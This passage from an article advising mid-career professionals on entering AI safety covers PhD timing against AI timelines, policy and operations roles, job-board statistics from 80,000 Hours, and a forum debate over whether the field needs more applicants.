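- **Automation comes in the early 2030s, or progress depends on building many more chips.** Very powerful AI arrives by the end of the 2030s. The student graduates between 2031 and 2033, probably with some important years left.
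- **Current methods stall.** There may then be a long plateau, and the PhD has plenty of time to pay off. Todd thinks this increasingly unlikely.

The review is right that uncertainty strengthens the case for a PhD. Suppose someone thinks horizons of three and 24 years, roughly the two forecasts above, are equally likely. The average is 13.5 years. If they knew the horizon was exactly that long, a five-year PhD would have to make them 59% more productive to make up for the lost working time. With the two possibilities, a 42% gain would be enough, because they would lose at most three years' work in the short scenario and have 19 years to benefit in the long one.

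That result changes if work matters more in the short scenario, as people who worry about fast progress tend to believe. If a year's work is worth five times as much in that scenario, a PhD has to make someone 105% more productive to be worthwhile, compared with only 18% for one year of retraining. So timelines matter much more to the PhD decision than 80,000 Hours allowed. A PhD may still be worthwhile for someone who would be an excellent research lead, has no good role open now and has found a supervisor who works on safety, but it probably isn't for an engineer who could do useful safety work this year.

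Some of the review's other reasons also apply better to 22-year-olds. A person with 20 years in engineering doesn't need two more to learn the basics of working life. Leaving a PhD isn't always easy, either. Ziegler went on leave from Stanford after two weeks, but Olsson stayed at New York University for three years. She spent the third trying to make the PhD work, and would have left after two if the university had been as flexible about leave as Stanford. Anyone who counts on being able to drop out should ask about the rules on leave before accepting a place, and ask their current employer whether they could come back.

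## Which other roles to consider, and how hard jobs are to get

Career-changers who decide against spending years learning ML can look for work that uses what they already know. An 80,000 Hours adviser writes in *How to have an impact when the job market is not cooperating* that technical people don't consider policy, communications or operations as often as they should. The argument is based on comparative advantage. If there are more excellent researchers than research jobs, someone who is excellent at research and only good at policy may achieve more in policy, where good people are scarcer.

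In its career guide, 80,000 Hours tells readers to list the career capital they already have, then ask people a few steps ahead of them what they could do over the next year to contribute most. It has no formula for matching experience to roles, but its career reviews are more specific. There it points people with government, legal or campaign experience towards policy, and people who have managed teams at growing startups or nonprofits towards running AI safety organisations. Both groups often lack what hiring managers call "context", meaning knowledge of AI safety and of an organisation's aims and strategy.

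### Policy and governance

AI governance and policy, which 80,000 Hours ranked above technical research in 2024, includes very different jobs. An older 80,000 Hours review listed six kinds of work: government, policy research, jobs inside AI companies, advocacy and lobbying, independent auditing of AI systems, and international coordination. It suggested testing policy research by writing responses to existing work and asking people in the field for feedback, and spending only a month or so on this unless the feedback is really encouraging or someone offers funding. Several experts had warned 80,000 Hours that a lot of governance research may turn out to be useless.

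80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* is a newer, more practical guide to one of the six. Applicants need to understand how AI systems work and what the main policy proposals are, but they don't need to be ML researchers. Experience in industry or technical research is often more useful than a generic policy background.

The formal barriers to federal jobs have little to do with ability. Most of these jobs require US citizenship and living in Washington or spending a lot of time there. Many are partisan, and even a past donation can tie an applicant to one party. Some require a security clearance, which can take many months and is generally denied to current marijuana users. Non-citizens would do better to look at think tanks, many of which hire them.

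Whether policy work suits someone depends heavily on temperament. Personal networks matter a great deal in Washington, and someone breaking into a new area may need 20 to 30 informal conversations just to work out which role would suit them. 80,000 Hours generally advises against starting in a low-level civil service job, because reaching a senior one usually takes a long time, but makes an exception for people who are already fairly senior. State governments move faster and their jobs are less competitive, although federal law could override what they do.

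80,000 Hours' career guide says that people with a graduate degree or a lot of work experience often wrongly believe they need another degree in policy. It says several months of well-chosen reading and networking are usually enough before applying for fellowships and jobs. Its example is Rashida Polk, who was a nurse for eight years before she decided to work on preventing pandemics. She joined the Horizon Fellowship, which helps people move into technology policy, and in under two years she was working on committee hearings about the origins of COVID-19.

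Polk's nursing experience was probably more relevant to pandemics than it would have been to AI. 80,000 Hours says in its guide to US government jobs that senior roles often require or strongly prefer an advanced degree, as do many fellowships. Someone with 20 years' experience and only a bachelor's degree should check the entry rules before counting on the short route.

Employers told MATS Research that many technically strong candidates don't understand how government works, including which agencies exist and how Congress differs from the executive branch. They thought people could learn much of this only from direct experience, through internships or mentors in government. MATS did only a few governance interviews, but they support choosing a fellowship like Polk's over private study.

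Policy work can also do harm. 80,000 Hours thinks the risk is higher in the US government than in most other governance jobs, because a bad law is much harder to reverse than a bad think tank report. Someone might tie AI safety to one political camp, give the impression that the risks are under control when they aren't, or help to suppress a technology that would have been very useful. 80,000 Hours advises people to avoid options with a large possible downside, learn from experienced people, and take on only as much influence as their abilities justify. A career-changer who is new to policy should probably start by working for someone else.

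### Running and growing organisations

AI safety organisations also need people to run them. In its 2026 review of this path, 80,000 Hours describes several jobs:

- Chief operating officers help to set strategy, then build the systems for hiring, pay and management that put it into practice.
- Chiefs of staff free up a chief executive's time, for example by leading a hiring round or drafting public statements.
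- Recruiting leads find candidates and work out how to test them.
- Programme managers design and run events, fellowships and publications, while research managers do similar work for research projects.

A top candidate for a senior role might have led operations while an organisation grew from a handful of people to 30, or from 30 to 100. Senior experience in consulting, technology companies, recruiting or other nonprofits is also useful. Research managers need some knowledge of the research they oversee, but much less than the researchers have.

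In two surveys, one by 80,000 Hours and one by a grantmaker, employers said senior management and operations positions were the hardest to fill. One expert said good programme managers were much harder to find than good researchers, because fewer people wanted the job. Operations work brings less recognition than research, and people with the right experience can often earn more elsewhere. They also tend to have demanding jobs and families, which leave little time for the courses and conferences where they might meet employers.

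Organisations often reject experienced applicants early, with only a vague explanation. 80,000 Hours says the usual reason is that the applicant didn't show enough context. This matters because a senior manager sometimes has to stand in for the organisation's leaders, and a team that thinks AI could cause human extinction within ten years will budget differently from an ordinary charity. Employers also want colleagues who believe in the mission, and many feel too busy to teach newcomers. They ask for less context in well-defined jobs, such as building HR or IT systems.

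Some of this context is easy to get. In 80,000 Hours' *High-impact roles hire differently. Here's what you need to know*, a staff member named Aaron recalls hiring an editor at Coefficient Giving in 2025. Several applicants said they were excited by its work in areas it had not funded since 2017, or had never funded. They could have avoided this mistake by spending an hour on its website. It takes far longer to learn to make budget decisions as the chief executive would, and there are few ways to practise this from outside the field.

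Many organisations therefore promote junior staff instead of hiring experienced outsiders. One expert told 80,000 Hours that they would accept several fewer years of management experience in a candidate with the right strategic judgement. 80,000 Hours suggests publishing something about AI safety, since several hiring managers find it easier to advance candidates who have done so. It also recommends short contracts, which let an employer see someone's work without committing to hire them permanently. It encourages people with relevant experience to apply before they feel like experts.

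Renn, one of the three career-changers 80,000 Hours interviewed along with Cameron, had more than ten years' experience at the UN and the Red Cross, where she managed communications during humanitarian emergencies. Her job search took five to six months. During that time, an 80,000 Hours adviser introduced her to the chief of staff at SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, who encouraged her to apply for a role she had missed on the job boards. She had also done contract work for an AI research lab during her search, which she thinks strengthened her application. She got the job within a few weeks and now leads SaferAI's communications strategy.

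Nathan managed $20 billion of investment funds, then studied for an MBA and a master's in computer science. He became head of finance at Goodfire, an interpretability startup, after filling in a general-interest form on its website, and says he got very lucky. Like Cameron, he thinks the field is short of people with ordinary business experience.

Renn got in after a personal introduction, and Nathan after applying without a specific vacancy. Their experience suggests that career-changers should spend a good part of their time contacting organisations directly, though two successes aren't enough to tell how often this works.

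### What employers want and what they advertise

Benjamin Todd and Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, surveyed 38 leaders in 2025. Some leaders thought a course or fellowship could provide enough context for jobs outside technical research if the applicants were talented or had one to three years of relevant experience. For policy jobs, one to three years of general policy experience is also plenty. According to 80,000 Hours, the leaders found it hardest to hire good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who understood AI safety.

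This is encouraging, but 80,000 Hours did not publish how many leaders gave each answer. The leaders were also describing what they would accept, and they may be more selective when they have 300 applications to review.

The 23 interviews by MATS Research, which focused mostly on technical work, help to explain the difference. Many employers reported a shortage of senior people who could supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality drops, so organisations with money to spend still hire only people who need little supervision. (Some larger organisations had enough managers, but internal limits on staff numbers stopped them from hiring.)

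Because hiring mistakes are damaging, the employers relied most on having worked with a candidate or on a recommendation from a colleague they trusted, which they considered better evidence than credentials, interviews or even publications. This disadvantages career-changers, whose best references usually come from people the employer has never heard of. MATS has an interest in this finding because its programme supplies such references, but Renn's introduction is consistent with it.

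Job adverts are a more systematic source. Between March 2023 and March 2026, 80,000 Hours listed 3,654 AI safety and security postings on its job board and tagged each with one or more main skills. The percentages add up to more than 100 because many jobs had several tags.

| Main skill | All 3,654 postings | 349 leadership postings |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 43% | 9% |
| Policy | 24% | 34% |
| Software engineering | 21% | 3% |
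| Operations | 19% | 36% |
| Information security | 19% | 6% |
| Management | 14% | 52% |

The operations figures are a little too high because the tag also covered strategy until mid-2024. A manager with no research background can still realistically aim for a range of leadership jobs. Security specialists also have good options, since almost half of the 645 postings at AI companies called for information security.

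Communications and finance are much smaller markets. Only 253 postings in three years had the outreach tag, and 43 had the finance tag, or about 14 a year. Most of those 43 also required operations skills, so an accountant who can also run an office has better prospects.

These figures are counts of adverts, so they don't show which jobs are hard to fill. A research post with 500 applicants counts the same as an operations post with no suitable applicants. The board also lists only jobs that 80,000 Hours considers promising, and it misses posts that organisations fill privately, probably including many senior ones.

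### Whether "we need more people" is misleading

Nick (2026) raised the applicants' complaint in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, a February 2026 post on the online forum of effective altruism. 80,000 Hours grew out of this movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. Nick wrote that every job on the job board seemed to attract hundreds of applicants, many with elite credentials, which didn't look like a shortage of people. Nick asked why organisations didn't create more jobs if the problems were urgent and they had money, and argued that if most people could help only by donating or volunteering, 80,000 Hours should say so plainly.

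Application numbers support the first part of the complaint. *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?*, an earlier forum post, reports that its writer applied for about 25 jobs. Each attracted hundreds of candidates, and one attracted more than 1,200. One organisation received 670 applications for a special-projects job. Many applications are poor, and employers complain of CVs that AI has tailored to the advert. But one hiring manager regularly found at least 20 candidates in a round who immediately looked qualified.

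Barnes replied to Nick that applicants with great credentials often lack the skills and context that a job requires. He also said that a field can need more people even when its organisations don't have the management capacity to take them on, because coordinating a growing team is very hard. He added that competition is especially strong at effective altruist organisations, and that there are many useful jobs elsewhere.

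Nick answered that an employer with 300 good applicants can demand an exact match, as in any competitive market. When technology companies urgently needed staff during the pandemic, they hired people who didn't quite fit and trained them. If management was the real constraint, organisations should spend more on managers and training. Another commenter, NickLaing, asked whether the field needed more jobs before it called for more people. Ebenezer Dukakis compared 80,000 Hours to a restaurant that accurately advertises its tacos all over the city but runs out after 50 customers, so the others have wasted a journey.

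Barnes's reply, that supervisors are scarce, explains why an organisation can have hundreds of applicants and still have an empty post. Employers interviewed by MATS independently described the same shortage. The technology companies in Nick's comparison had far more managers to train recruits. Many of them also laid off staff soon afterwards, so their hiring is a doubtful model for AI safety organisations.

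The reply is much weaker as a defence of the message. If the shortage is of managers and people with unusual combinations of skills, a general call for more people will attract many applicants whom nobody has time to train. The commenter Ula Zarosa doubted that anyone could explain this without putting off the rare people whom organisations need. But a more exact request needn't put them off. "We need people who have run a growing organisation and understand AI safety" is more useful to them than "we need you", and it helps everyone else avoid wasted effort. 80,000 Hours comes fairly close to this in its review of scaling organisations, where it names the jobs and is open about how much context they require.

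### Whether employers undervalue outside experience

In the same discussion, Alex Parry argued that organisations give too much weight to experience within effective altruism or their own cause, so someone with two years in the field can beat a candidate who has held far more responsible jobs elsewhere. He based this on conversations with many mid-career applicants and said he was open to other explanations.

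Another career-changer, a public health worker with more than 20 years' experience, mostly in government, said several people in AI safety had told them that former government employees were too rigid for the field. Applicants have also been asked which events they attended and whether they knew the community's vocabulary, which is a poor test of whether someone can run a finance department.

Some evidence supports the employers' view. One organisation found that candidates with impressive operations CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials, while someone with a less obvious background did very well. The hiring research that 80,000 Hours cites in its career guide also found that years of experience in a field barely predict performance. But that is no reason to prefer years spent in AI safety, and nobody appears to have measured whether context predicts performance any better. Without that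 evidence, work tests are probably the fairest way to compare an outsider with an insider.

Those tests can take applicants a lot of time. One senior professional applying for a job managing a small team went through eight stages over eight months, including two work tests that took eight hours in total. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that these processes are longer than most in the private sector, though organisations usually pay for the tests. It adds that reaching the late stages can help even applicants who are rejected, because employers recommend good candidates to each other. Coefficient Giving rejected Aaron in 2018 but referred him to the Centre for Effective Altruism, which hired him.

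### How many people succeed

80,000 Hours has not published the share of career-changers who find work in AI safety. It says it has helped many mid-career professionals make the move, but the three it interviewed had all succeeded. MATS reports that 80% of people who took part in its programme before 2025 went on to work in the field. Those people had already passed a demanding selection, so the figure doesn't show a typical applicant's odds either. Many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

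Interviews with people trying to enter the field are less encouraging. Thirteen professionals with an average of 15 years' experience, in fields such as law, policy and technology, called it the most complicated career change they had ever made. In the full group of 18, seven had reached a point where carrying on no longer felt sustainable. Five had started building something of their own instead. The interviewers found most of the group through an earlier article about hiring problems, which probably attracted people who were struggling. They also did not separate those who had found jobs from those still looking, so their figures can't provide a success rate.

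*Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* (Marais, 2026) is by a freelance web designer who began to prioritise the move in late 2025 and was still working on it in June 2026. Accounts like hers are useful because the writer doesn't yet know the outcome.

The number of applicants for each job makes the odds of finding work look worse than they are, because the same people apply for many jobs. Suppose, for illustration, that each job attracts 300 applications and each person applies for 20 jobs. That makes 15 people for every job, so about one person in 15 would get a job. The odds also vary a lot between people. An experienced operations manager who has written well about AI safety should do much better than average, and someone who sends the same CV to every organisation will do worse.

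For those who don't get an offer, *How to have an impact when the job market is not cooperating* suggests, much as Todd does, building scarce skills and some savings in another job while staying in touch with the field. Before AI policy was a recognised career, some people worked on unrelated policy and read about AI in their own time. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, governments suddenly wanted advice, and those people already knew how policy worked.
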